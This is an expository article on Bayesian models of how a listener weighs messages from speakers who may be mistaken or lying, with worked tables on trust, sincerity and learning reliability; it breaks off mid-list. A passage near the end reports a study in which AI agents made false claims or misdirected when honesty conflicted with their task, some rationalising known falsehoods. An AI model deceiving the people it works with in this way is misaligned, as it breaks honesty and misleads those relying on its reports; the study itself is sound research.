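# How an AI agent should weigh messages against its own observations: Bayesian models

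## What a listener has to work out from a message

An agent learns about the world by observing it and by hearing about it from others. Bayesian models of communication handle both with the same mathematics. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and each observation or message shifts those probabilities by a definite amount. The *speaker* sends a message, the *listener* decides what to conclude from it, and the *state* is the fact about the world that the listener wants to know. Either party may be a person, a robot or a language model. Messages are harder to use than observations because a speaker chose to send them and may be wrong or lying.

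*How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) starts with a hotel guest in Palo Alto deciding whether to take a coat. She expects a morning of about 60 degrees Fahrenheit, give or take 5. Her friend Joe checks the weather and tells her it is 45, but he is putting on shorts and a T-shirt. His app may be set to Chicago, or he may be a prankster. A foreign power may also have hacked him, which is more plausible if Joe is a piece of software.

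### Competence and sincerity

The Chicago app and the prank make Joe's message unreliable in different ways. If the app is wrong, Joe believes that it is 45 and says so, but his belief does not follow the weather. If he is pranking her, his belief may be accurate, but his message does not follow it. *Competence* is how closely a speaker's beliefs follow the state, and *sincerity* is how closely its messages follow its beliefs. The listener's *trust* is its current probability that the speaker is both competent and sincere.

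If Joe believed it was 45, he would probably put on a coat, so his shorts are evidence for a prank over an honest mistake. If he wears shorts in all weathers, they aren't evidence either way. The guest got this evidence by watching Joe, and it bears on the temperature only through what it suggests about his beliefs.

A speaker can be both mistaken and dishonest. Suppose Joe's app shows 45, the temperature in Chicago, and he believes it is the temperature in Palo Alto. He decides to fool the guest by saying "60". If it really is 60 in Palo Alto, he has told her the truth by accident, but he has still tried to lie. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* defines a lie as a message that the sender believes is false and sends in order to deceive. If Joe had honestly reported the app's 45, he would have been wrong, but he would not have lied.

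Psychologists make the same distinction. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) separates vigilance about a speaker's competence from vigilance about the speaker's motives, and reports that most research since 2010 has focused on competence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easier to follow for a plain sensor reading, because there is no speaker to account for. In the tiger game, a standard test problem, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open a door or listen for a growl. In Gmytrasiewicz's version, it hears the growl from the tiger's side 60% of the time.

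Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is in one state than in the other. An agent hears a growl from the left with probability 0.6 if the tiger is on the left and 0.4 if it is on the right, so the ratio is 1.5. If the agent starts at even odds, one growl from the left moves it to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6 that the tiger is on the left. A second raises the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 0.69, and seven in a row give about 17 to 1, or 0.94. If the agent's hearing were 85% accurate instead of 60%, the ratio would be 5.7, and two growls would be enough to reach 0.97.

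The guest can use the same rule to work out how strong Joe's report must be to make 45 degrees as probable as 60. If her "give or take 5" is one standard deviation of a bell curve, then 45 is three standard deviations below 60, and she starts out thinking 60 is about 90 times as probable as 45. So Joe must be about 90 times as likely to say "45" on a 45-degree morning as on a 60-degree one. If he is certain to say "45" when it is 45, the chance that he says it when it is 60, because of the app, the prank or anything else, can be at most about 1 in 90. She could look up that figure for a thermometer in its manual, but for Joe she has to estimate it from what she knows about him.

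### From the state to the message

Between the weather and Joe's words lie several steps: his app shows him something, he forms a belief, and he decides what to say. Gmytrasiewicz's factorisation has one term for each. Write *s* for the state, *o* for what the speaker observes and *m* for the message. Write θ for the *speaker model*, meaning what the listener supposes about the speaker's beliefs, senses, options and aims, and θ′ for that model once the speaker has taken in its observation. With the sum over what the listener cannot see written out,

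p(s, θ′ | m) ∝ Σ p(m | θ′) · p(θ′ | o, θ) · p(o | s, θ) · p(s, θ)

The sum runs over the observations the speaker may have made and the models that may have described it beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the listener works out the right-hand side for every combination of *s* and θ′ and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Read from right to left, in the order in which things happen, the factors ask:

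- p(s, θ): what did the listener believe about the state and the speaker before the message came? The guest expected about 60, and had some suspicion of Joe and of his app.
- p(o | s, θ): how probable is it that the speaker observed this, if the state is *s*? On a 60-degree morning, would Joe's app show 45?
- p(θ′ | o, θ): what would the speaker believe after observing it? Joe might take the figure as it stands, or he might notice the word "Chicago" at the top of the screen.
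- p(m | θ′): would a speaker with these beliefs and aims send this message? This is the sincerity term.

The two middle factors together describe the speaker's competence, and the last describes its sincerity. A message changes the listener's belief about the state only if the whole chain carries information. If the app is stuck at 45, Joe's reading is equally probable in every state, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however honest Joe is. The ratio is also 1 if Joe says "45" whatever he believes, even if the app is excellent. Gmytrasiewicz considers sincerity the hardest factor to handle, and derives it by modelling the speaker as choosing messages that serve its own aims.

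The left-hand side contains two unknowns, so one message changes the listener's opinion of both the speaker and the state. If the guest expected 60 and hears "45", she should think it more likely than before that the morning is cold, and also that something is wrong with Joe or his app. How much each belief changes depends on how sure she was beforehand about the weather and about Joe and his app.

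Simpler models leave out the speaker's beliefs. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), the listener multiplies its prior belief by a model of the speaker's policy, which gives the probability of the message directly from the state. The paper's concrete example is a naive listener that takes whatever the speaker states about a feature to be true with probability 1 − ε. For a yes-or-no feature with symmetrical errors, that amounts to a likelihood ratio of (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 when ε is 0.1. This ratio is enough for a guest who has only Joe's word and only wants the temperature, but it doesn't let her use the shorts as evidence or judge whether asking Joe to look at his app again would help.

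Philosophers reached a similar separation without the formula. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, holds that a hearer needs some knowledge about S to get from "S asserted that P" to "P". She insists on keeping the hearer's own evidence for P apart from the evidence that the assertion provides, because otherwise an account of testimony cannot handle a trustworthy speaker who contradicts strong evidence from elsewhere. The factorisation does this by putting the hearer's own evidence about the weather in the prior and the assertion in the other factors, and it combines them only in the result.

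Fricker's opponents hold that a hearer may presume a speaker trustworthy without evidence, unless special circumstances give reason for doubt. Bayes' rule does not settle that dispute, because it does not supply the starting probability the guest needs that Joe is honest and well informed. In Bayesian terms, a presumption of trust is roughly a high starting probability, and Fricker requires the hearer to have reasons for it.

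### POMDPs, interactive POMDPs and nesting levels

So far the guest has only updated her beliefs, but she also has to act on them. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a model of one agent that acts on its beliefs because it cannot see the state. It specifies the possible states, the agent's actions, how the actions change the state, the possible observations, how probable each observation is, and the rewards. The agent's belief sums up everything it has seen, so the guest can forget the individual growls and keep one probability.

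*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in a journal in 2005) uses a tiger game in which an agent gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for finding the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Its hearing is 85% accurate. With a single move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. If it starts from even odds, one growl makes it only 85% sure, but two growls from the same side make it more than 90% sure.

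A POMDP treats other agents, such as Joe, as noise in the environment. When Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add a second agent to the tiger game, the POMDP agent behaves as if each door opened by itself with probability 0.1 on every turn. Growls become less informative because the tiger may have moved between them, and the agent cannot learn what the other agent tends to do, however long the game lasts.

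Their remedy, the *interactive POMDP*, expands the state to include a model of the other agent alongside the state of the physical world. The agent holds beliefs over these pairs, and the model may include the other agent's beliefs and preferences. Neither agent can directly observe or change the other's model, so the guest has to infer what Joe believes from what he says and does.

Joe may have beliefs about the guest too, including beliefs about what she believes of him, and this could go on forever. The *nesting level* sets where it stops. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world. An agent at level 1 also has beliefs about level-0 agents, an agent at level 2 about level-1 agents, and so on. No agent can model another as more sophisticated than itself. Each added level requires much more computation. With ten candidate models at each level, a level-3 problem requires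 solving roughly a thousand POMDPs.

Gmytrasiewicz illustrates nesting with the puzzle of Cheryl's birthday. Cheryl lists ten dates: May 15, 16 and 19; June 17 and 18; July 14 and 16; August 14, 15 and 17. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says he does not know the birthday, and knows that Bernard does not know it either. Only the 18th and the 19th occur once, so Albert can be sure that Bernard does not know only if the month is neither May nor June. Bernard replies that he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th, since that day occurs in both remaining months. Albert then says he knows it too. August still has two possible dates, so the birthday must be July 16.

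None of these remarks mentions a date. To use even the first remark, the audience has to model Albert's model of Bernard, which is nesting level 2. A *literal listener*, which has no model of the speaker's beliefs or aims, would learn nothing from the conversation. *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) places such a listener at level 0, where the hierarchy ends.

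### Where the approach comes from

Albert and Bernard are sincere, and most theories of communication assume that everyone is. The philosopher Paul Grice gave this assumption its classic form in 1975 with his maxim of quality, under which speakers say what is true and listeners can believe them. Work on teams of cooperating agents often went further and had the agents simply report their latest observations, which leaves a listener nothing to interpret.

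The original interactive POMDP had no messages. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019), in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, added them to create the *communicative interactive POMDP*, or CIPOMDP. They believed theirs was the first work to drop Grice's assumption that speakers cooperate, so their agents may lie or tell the truth as it suits them. Without messages, a CIPOMDP reduces to an interactive POMDP, and without other agents as well, to an ordinary POMDP. Gmytrasiewicz's 2020 paper gives the full derivation, but in its only worked example two friendly agents report their beliefs truthfully. It sketches the deceptive case in a paragraph and leaves the detailed study for later, so in 2020 the framework allowed for lying, but Gmytrasiewicz had not yet shown how well a listener would cope with it.

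In related work, philosophers assign a source a degree of reliability and ask how much its reports should count. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare the leading Bayesian models and find that subtle differences in assumptions make the models behave differently.

### What the listener has to combine

A listener in a CIPOMDP updates its prior belief using its own actions and observations and the messages it has sent and received. *Modeling deception*, a page for general readers from the College of Engineering at Gmytrasiewicz's university, the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes the same combination.

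The calculation has to include actions because they change the state and determine how informative an observation is. In Gmytrasiewicz's tiger game, a growl carries information only if both agents were listening. Once either agent opens a door, the game randomly resets the tiger's position, so whatever the agent had worked out about the old position is useless.

Silence counts as a message too. If Joe always warns the guest about cold mornings and says nothing today, she can infer that this morning probably isn't cold.

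The messages she has sent matter because they may change what Joe believes, though not the weather, and therefore how much she can learn from his next message. Suppose she told him last night that she had heard it would be 45, and this morning, without having looked at anything, he tells her that it will be 45. He is repeating her own evidence, and if she treats it as new, she is *double counting* and grows more confident although neither of them has learned anything. To avoid this error, she has to keep track of what she told Joe and what he has seen since. The CIPOMDP update does this automatically because it includes a model of how the speaker came to its beliefs.

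## Updating on one message from a speaker who may be lying or mistaken

The update is easiest to follow when the state has only two values, L and R, as in the tiger game. Suppose the listener at first considers them equally likely, and its own sensor is 85% accurate. The speaker's beliefs are 80% accurate, and the listener thinks the speaker is sincere with probability 0.7. An insincere speaker says the opposite of what it believes. The speaker says "L".

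Fricker's distinction between an assertion and the fact asserted matters here, because the listener has learned only that the speaker said "L". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) draws the same distinction in training data. It proposes recording "source S asserted X" separately from verified measurements, so that even a false claim enters the data as a true statement about what someone said. The listener's task is to explain the assertion, and it can do so in five steps:

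1. List the types of speaker it may be dealing with. Here they are a sincere one and an inverting one.
2. Write down how probable the message is for each type in each state. The sincere speaker says "L" with probability 0.8 if the state is L and 0.2 if it is R. For the inverting speaker the two figures change places.
3. Multiply each figure by the prior probability of that state and type, and by the probability of the listener's own observation in that state.
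4. Divide each product by the sum of them all, so that the results add up to 1.
5. Add up the results for state L to get the belief in L, and the results for the sincere speaker to get the probability of sincerity.

For a listener whose sensor showed R, the calculation looks like this:

| State | Speaker | Prior | Sensor shows R | Speaker says "L" | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
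| L | sincere | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.0420 | 0.20 |
| L | inverting | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.0045 | 0.02 |
| R | sincere | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.29 |
| R | inverting | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.1020 | 0.49 |

The message raises the probability of L from 0.15, based on the sensor alone, to about 0.22, and lowers the probability that the speaker is sincere from 0.70 to about 0.49. Each row is a possible explanation of the disagreement. The most likely is that the speaker knows the state is R and is lying (0.49), followed by an honest mistake (0.29) and a faulty sensor reading (0.20). In the remaining case (0.02), the speaker wrongly believed R, tried to lie, and told the truth by accident.

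If the sensor had shown L, the same steps would give about 0.90 for L and 0.85 for sincerity. Agreement raises both figures.

The message has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, compared with 5.7 for the sensor. The message's ratio would have been 4 if the listener had known the speaker was sincere.

A listener with no sensor would raise its belief in L from 0.50 to 0.62 on hearing "L", but would still put the probability that the speaker is sincere at 0.70. When L and R are equally likely, a sincere speaker and an inverting one are equally likely to say "L", so hearing it is no evidence of which type is speaking. After the message, though, the probability that the speaker was sincere depends on the state. It is 0.90 if the state turns out to be L and 0.37 if it turns out to be R. A listener that kept only the two probabilities, 0.62 and 0.70, would lose this link. If its sensor then showed R,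 it would correctly lower its belief in L to 0.22 but could not revise its opinion of the speaker.

Each prior in the table is the probability of the state multiplied by the probability of the speaker's type, which assumes that the two are independent. Merdes and colleagues consider this reasonable for most claims, such as whether vaccines cause autism, because the truth of the claim doesn't affect who is a reliable source about it. They make an exception for the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias, because its truth would make the people reporting on it less reliable. The assumption also fails when the state gives the speaker a reason to lie, as guilt does for a suspect. When the assumption fails, the listener must give each pair of state and type its own prior.

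### Speakers who err, guess or invert

In the example, a bad speaker says the opposite of what it believes. A bad speaker might also be sincere but poorly informed, or answer at random. The next table keeps the probability of a good speaker (sincere and 80% accurate) at 0.7 and changes what the other 0.3 represents. In every row, the sensor has shown R and the speaker has said "L".

| The bad speaker | Likelihood ratio of its "L" | Belief in L if the listener is sure the speaker is bad | Belief in L if the speaker is good with probability 0.7 | Probability afterwards that the speaker is good |
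|---|---|---|---|---|
| is sincere but only 60% accurate | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| answers at random | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| says the opposite of what it believes | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

A listener that knows a speaker is an inverter can simply reverse its messages, because an inverter's "L" is exactly as strong evidence for R as a sincere speaker's "R". Merdes and colleagues give the example of a measuring instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. Its readings are still informative because they depend on the temperature. A random speaker's answers, like the readings of Joe's stuck app, have a likelihood ratio of 1, so reversing them doesn't help.

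A speaker known to always say the opposite of the truth is more useful than one known to guess, because the listener can reverse its messages. The order changes when the listener doesn't know which kind of speaker it has. The possibility of an inverter then weakens a message more than the possibility of a guesser, because an inverter's message is evidence for the opposite answer, while a guesser's is no evidence either way. If a speaker knows the answer to a yes-or-no question but lies half the time, and the listener can't tell when, its message is no more informative than a coin flip.

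Some models leave out the inverter, a speaker who systematically lies. Merdes and colleagues see a practical argument for this if such speakers are rare. A listener that never looks for systematic liars never mistakes an honest speaker for one, although it also cannot recognise a real one.

### Bovens and Hartmann's formula

The best-known model without inverters comes from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They treat a source as either fully reliable or fully random. A reliable source makes a claim if the claim is true and denies it if it is false. A random source makes the claim with the same probability, *a*, either way. They developed the model for scientific instruments and in 2003 applied it to witnesses as well, in their book *Bayesian Epistemology*. If *h* is the prior probability of the claim and *r* the probability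 that the source is reliable, then after the source has made the claim its probability is

h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

The numerator covers the cases in which the claim is true and the source makes it, whether because it is reliable or by chance. The denominator adds the cases in which the claim is false and a random source makes it anyway. Merdes and colleagues give the matching formula for trust, hr / (hr + a(1 − r)), where the listener expects a reliable source to make the claim with probability *h* and a random one with probability *a*. Trust rises if *h* is greater than *a* and falls if it is smaller.

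When the sensor shows R, *h* is 0.15. If *r* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.5, the speaker's "L" raises the probability of L to 0.50 and lowers trust to 0.41. A reliable source in this model never makes an honest mistake, so either the sensor is wrong or the speaker is guessing. The probability of L and trust therefore both change more than in the random row of the table above, where they end at 0.30 and 0.58.

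Although hardly anyone answers at random, Merdes and colleagues defend the model as the least a listener can assume about an unknown source, with *a* representing the listener's ignorance of how a bad source arrives at an answer. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to this and treats unreliable sources as systematically biased instead. For a single message, a source that nearly always makes the same claim is one with *a* close to 1. With *h* and *r* as before, a message of "L" from this source would raise the probability of L only to about 0.37, and trust in the source would fall to 0.26.

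Bovens and Hartmann's full model also covers a source that reports evidence for a claim and leaves the listener to judge whether the claim is true. In an example from Merdes and colleagues, a doctor might tell a patient that he has a disease, or only that his blood shows raised levels of a marker for it. If *h*, *r* and *a* are all one half, a report of the disease raises its probability to 0.75. If three quarters of people with the disease and a quarter of people without it have the marker, a report of the marker raises the probability of disease only to 0.625.

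The same reasoning explains why people distrust some surprising messages more than others. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares a family member's text asking for money, which makes the reader worry about the relative, with the same request from an acquaintance, which looks like a scam. Suppose that one person in ten is in need, that a relative asks for money half the time when in need and 5% of the time otherwise, and that an acquaintance asks a tenth as often in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 10 for both, so a reader who never considered a scam would draw the same conclusion from either text. Now add a 1% chance that the text comes from a scammer, who always asks. The probability of a scam becomes about 10% for the relative's text and 52% for the acquaintance's. The paper describes the standard Bayesian model as assuming complete trust in the stated source of a signal.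 Including the scammer as a possible sender removes that assumption while keeping Bayes' rule.

An improbable claim doesn't always count against the person making it. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives the example of fair lotteries, where every result is improbable only because it is so specific. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and a witness is reliable with probability 0.7. If he reports that ticket 417 won, and an unreliable witness would have picked a number at random, then the claim's prior probability *h* and the probability *a* that an unreliable witness would make it are both 0.001. Trust in him stays at 0.7, and the probability that ticket 417 won rises from 0.001 to 0.70. If he instead reports that his own ticket won, and an unreliable witness would say so half the time, the probability that the claim is true is only about 0.006, and trust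 in him falls to about 0.005. The results differ because an unreliable witness is much more likely to make the second claim, even though both claims had the same prior probability.

### Telling a mistake from a lie

In the first table a contradicted message counted against the speaker's sincerity only because the listener took its 80% accuracy for granted. Suppose now that the listener is unsure of both. Write *c* for the speaker's accuracy and *s* for the probability that it is sincere on any one occasion. If it otherwise says the opposite of what it believes, the probability that a message is true is

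sc + (1 − s)(1 − c)

With *s* at 0.7 and *c* at 0.8, this comes to 0.62. The result is the same for a speaker that is always sincere but only 62% accurate, and for one that knows everything but lies 38% of the time. A listener that later learns only whether each message was true can estimate this value to any precision, but cannot tell which of the three speakers it has.

The agent therefore needs evidence that bears differently on competence and sincerity. A convenient way to keep track of such evidence is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with a node for each uncertain matter and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities given its causes. In *Legal idioms* (2013), Lagnado, Fenton and Neil build such networks for testimony and apply them to a real robbery case, in which a minicab driver picked out a suspect at an identification parade. In their simplest version,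 the suspect starts with a 1% chance of being guilty. The driver would pick him out with probability 0.9 if he were guilty and 0.1 if he were innocent, so the identification raises the chance of guilt to about 8%. The 0.1 covers every reason the driver might pick out an innocent suspect. Giving the driver's reliability its own node makes it possible to add evidence that concerns only his reliability.

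The suspect's grandmother gave him an alibi, but it failed because she could not say which night she was talking about. The court of appeal quashed the conviction because the judge had not explained to the jury that a false alibi doesn't automatically imply guilt. Her vagueness about the date is evidence of a poor memory, and if she was merely confused, the alibi's failure is only weak evidence about whether he committed the robbery, though it might be stronger evidence if she was lying to protect him.

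Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, model deception directly. In their example, police investigate whether a suspect is the mob's hitman, with a prior probability of 10%. Two inspectors report on him. Each is normally right 95% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that both work for the mob, in which case they know the truth and always lie. If both say he is the hitman, the probability that they are corrupt rises from 10% to about 52%. If both say he isn't, it falls to about 1%, because honest inspectors would usually say the same. If they disagree, it falls to zero, since corrupt inspectors would tell the same lie.

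The second inspector's report helps distinguish lying from error. Suppose the suspect turns out to be innocent. If one inspector had accused him, the chance that this was an honest mistake would be about 31%. If both had accused him, the chance would be about 2%, because the inspectors are much more likely to both lie for their shared employer than to make the same mistake independently. This assumes that honest mistakes are independent, but two inspectors who had read the same faulty file could easily make the same mistake.

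Reports from outsiders help too. Suppose both inspectors accuse the suspect, and then an independent expert who is right 95% of the time also examines the evidence. If the expert agrees with the inspectors, the probability of corruption drops from 52% to about 6%. If the expert disagrees, it rises to about 93%.

Pilditch and colleagues gave this problem to 180 people, along with the probabilities needed to solve it. When both inspectors said the suspect was not the hitman, only 10% of participants saw that corruption had become less likely. When the inspectors contradicted each other, participants put the probability of corruption at 25% on average, although the correct answer was zero. After a forensic expert had reported, between 56% and 77% of participants, depending on the condition, correctly judged whether corruption had become more or less likely. Their numerical estimates were still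 too high or too low in most conditions.

Evidence about what the speaker could see is also useful, but it can mislead. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a referee who makes a wrong call because he honestly believes there has been a bribe. He has all the relevant information but is too paranoid to interpret it correctly. A listener that concluded he was lying because he had the facts would be wrong. To avoid this mistake, it would also have to know how well he interprets information.

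### How honest to assume a speaker is

Watching a speaker is a poor substitute for this analysis, though many people think they can spot a liar that way. Graham's *Deception detection research* reviews the psychological evidence. A meta-analysis of 206 studies by Bond and DePaulo (2006) found that people tell lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Police officers and judges did no better than students. In a survey covering 75 countries, the sign of lying that people named most often was averted gaze. Honest people who are anxious to be believed also tend to look deceptive.

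If the 54% accuracy holds equally for lies and truths, the impression that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A listener that put the chance of a lie at 30% should raise it to about 33% on forming that impression. Graham uses these results against Fricker, who relies on hearers' ability to notice signs of insincerity. She replied that laboratory lies may be unlike real ones, and he answers that the meta-analysis included high-stakes lies told outside the laboratory, where people's accuracy was about the same.

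With such weak cues, much depends on the listener's prior probability that the speaker is sincere. In the tiger example with the sensor showing R, if that prior is 50%, the message "L" leaves the listener's probability of L at 0.15. A prior of 90% would raise it to 0.33, and 100% would raise it to 0.41. At 30%, the listener would take the message as evidence for R, and the probability of L would drop to 0.10. In a model by Olsson (2011) that allows for consistent liars, the listener's priors similarly determine whether a report counts for or against a claim, which Merdes and colleagues find troubling.

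Laboratory studies are a poor guide for setting the prior, because in most of them half the statements are lies. Most statements in ordinary life are honest, and Merdes and colleagues add that communication would hardly be worthwhile if they weren't. But speakers differ greatly. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, cite research in which a very small minority told about half of all lies. A listener meeting someone new can start from the average for the situation and adjust it as that person's record grows.

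Street and colleagues tested whether people use the situation in this way. They told 80 participants about players of a trivia game who had all denied cheating, some of them falsely. The participants first learned how often players were truthful when they showed a certain cue, such as a higher-pitched voice or pauses in mid-sentence. The players were invented, so the experimenters could set these rates anywhere from 20% to 80%. They then told half the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and the other half that it was so hard that most players must have cheated and lied. Finally, the participants judged 80 more players without feedback.

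When a cue was uninformative because players who showed it told the truth half the time, participants believed 67% of the denials if they thought the game was easy and 41% if they thought it was hard. This gap shrank as the cue became more informative.

We would expect this from Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds of honesty are 1.5 to 1 in the easy game and 1 to 1.5 in the hard game. With an uninformative cue, the probability of honesty is 0.60 in the easy game and 0.40 in the hard one, a gap of 20 points. If a cue that is right 80% of the time indicates honesty, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.73, a gap of 13 points. Switching from the hard game to the easy one multiplies the odds by the same factor with either cue, but it changes the probability less when the cue has already moved it far from 0.5.

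Street and colleagues also considered a rival explanation, in which people use whichever of the cue and the context is more informative and ignore the other. The Bayesian model fitted the averaged data somewhat better, with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points against 9.4 for the rival, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two models fitted individual participants about equally well. On data held back from the fitting, the Bayesian model's error was smaller by less than two points, and both models had errors of more than 25 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rely on context when cues are weak, but much weaker evidence that they do so by Bayes' rule. Every group also received some information about the game, so the experiment did not measure what people assume about honesty without it.

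A prior for honesty based on human conversation may be badly wrong for AI speakers. *Trilemma* (2026) put AI agents in situations where honesty conflicted with completing a task or keeping a secret. In one such setting with 100 agents, 30 made false claims and another 34 misdirected. Adding a paragraph asking for honesty to their instructions made no real difference, with 28 making false claims and 38 misdirecting. These situations were designed to create a conflict, so the rates don't show how often AI agents deceive in general. They do suggest that a listener should set its prior by the speaker's situation, and should not raise it just because the speaker has instructions to be honest.

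*Trilemma* also found cases that are hard to classify as error or lying. In its main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false. Of these, 18 argued away their doubt before sending the claim, and 12 of those 18 ended up treating it as true. If treating a claim as true counts as believing it, those 12 believed what they sent when they sent it, and all of them would have passed a sincerity test at that moment.

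## Learning how far to trust a speaker from its record

A listener that starts with a poor estimate of a speaker's reliability can correct it by keeping a record of the speaker's messages. How fast it learns depends on what it can compare those messages with. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes *outcome-based* updating, in which the listener eventually finds out which messages were true, from *belief-based* updating, in which it never does and has to judge the messages by its own uncertain beliefs.

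### When the truth comes out later

Call the probability that a speaker's message is true its *reliability*, and write it as *x*. The listener doesn't know *x*, so its trust takes the form of a distribution over the possible values. The usual choice is a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to

x^(α − 1) · (1 − x)^(β − 1)

and whose mean is α/(α + β). A true message multiplies the density by *x* and a false one multiplies it by 1 − *x*. Bayes' rule therefore reduces to counting: the listener adds 1 to α for each true message and 1 to β for each false one.

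Suppose the listener starts at Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 0.5, and 8 of the next 10 messages prove true. Its trust becomes Beta(10, 4), with a mean of 10/14, or 0.71. This is lower than the observed success rate of 0.8 because the prior still pulls the mean toward 0.5. The speaker's next message has a likelihood ratio of 10/4, or 2.5. If 80 of 100 messages had proved true, the mean would be 0.79 and the ratio 3.7. The longer record also makes trust harder to shift. One more false message would lower the mean from 0.71 to 0.67 after the short record, but only from 0.79 to 0.78 after the long one.

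A single reliability figure can mislead when the speaker is more accurate in one state than in the other. A speaker that always says "L" also scores 8 out of 10 if the state happens to be L on eight occasions. The listener can avoid this problem by estimating accuracy separately for each state, just as doctors use one accuracy figure for a pregnancy test in women who are pregnant and another in women who are not. If the listener starts with a Beta(2, 2) prior for each state, it estimates that this speaker says "L" with probability 0.83 when the state is L and 0.67 when it is R. The likelihood ratio for an "L" message is then only 1.25, and it approaches 1 as the record grows.

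Counting assumes that the speaker's reliability stays the same, so it doesn't protect against a speaker that earns trust to abuse it later. It also assumes that the listener learns the outcomes for certain. Von Sydow and his co-authors point out that people don't observe even a pregnancy directly, only a belly and later a baby, though for practical purposes the baby confirms it.

### A listener with only its own sensor

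Often the listener never finds out for certain whether a message was true, and can only compare messages with its own noisy observations. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz designed their literal (level-0) listener for this case. It treats messages as if the environment produced them with fixed but unknown probabilities, which it tries to learn. They needed a level-0 listener that could learn from messages because a level-1 agent has no reason to send messages to a listener that ignores them.

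In their small example, the sensor is 85% accurate and the speaker's reliability is 0, 0.5 or 1, each with probability one third. The two states are equally likely at the start. The sensor shows L and the speaker says "L":

| State | Reliability | Prior | Sensor shows L | Speaker says "L" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1/6 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| L | 1 | 1/6 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.57 |
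| R | 0 | 1/6 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| R | 1 | 1/6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The belief in L is 0.85, the same as from the sensor alone. Before the message, the listener considered a perfect speaker and a perfect inverter equally likely, and its average estimate of the speaker's reliability was 0.5. It therefore expected "L" equally in both states, so the message had a likelihood ratio of 1.

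The message changes the listener's opinion of the speaker. The probability that the speaker's reliability is 1 rises from a third to 0.57, and the probability that it is 0 falls to 0.10. This is because the sensor has made L the more likely state, and in that state a speaker with reliability 1 says "L" and one with reliability 0 doesn't.

What the listener has learned about the speaker helps it with new questions. Its average estimate of the speaker's reliability is now 0.73, so if the tiger moves to a random door and the speaker says "L" again, the message has a likelihood ratio of 2.75 and would raise the belief in L from 0.50 to 0.73 without a sensor reading.

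Over many such rounds, the listener learns how reliable the speaker is from how often the speaker agrees with the listener's sensor. If the sensor is 85% accurate, a speaker that is right 80% of the time agrees with it 71% of the time, and one that guesses at random agrees 50% of the time. These agreement rates are closer together than the speakers' true reliabilities of 80% and 50%, so the listener needs about 2.6 times as many messages to estimate the first speaker's reliability as precisely as it could with known outcomes. If the sensor were only 60% accurate, like the hearing in Gmytrasiewicz's tiger game, the listener would need nearly 40 times as many messages as with known outcomes. These figures assume that the listener knows its sensor's accuracy and that the speaker's errors are independent of the sensor's.

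So a listener whose own observations are accurate is also better at learning whom to trust. Horner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, reach a similar result for judges who face competing sources of uncertain reliability. The better a judge's own information is, the better its chances of working out which source is the expert and so of reaching the right answer. Exposure to the same sources may therefore widen the gap between well-informed and badly informed audiences.

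### Counting messages in each state

The full version of the literal listener handles more than two messages. In a CIPOMDP a message is itself a probability distribution, such as "80% left". Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz sort these into three ranges and add the option of no message, which makes four possibilities. A *Dirichlet distribution* extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes by keeping one count for each, and the listener keeps one Dirichlet for each state. It estimates the probability of a message in a given state as

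(times this message came in this state + 1) / (all messages in this state + 4)

If ten messages came while the tiger was on the left and six of them were in the "probably left" range, the estimate is 7/14, or 0.5. All the counts start equal, so the listener doesn't assume at first that "left" means left. If the growls it hears keep coming from the right when the speaker says "left", it will learn to treat "left" as evidence that the tiger is on the right.

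The difficulty is that the listener never knows for certain where the tiger was when a message came, so it doesn't know which state's count to increase. It therefore holds a probability for every combination of a state and a table of counts. The exact update has four steps:

1. Take each combination that the listener considered possible, with its old probability.
2. Copy the table and add 1 to the entry for the old state and the message just received.
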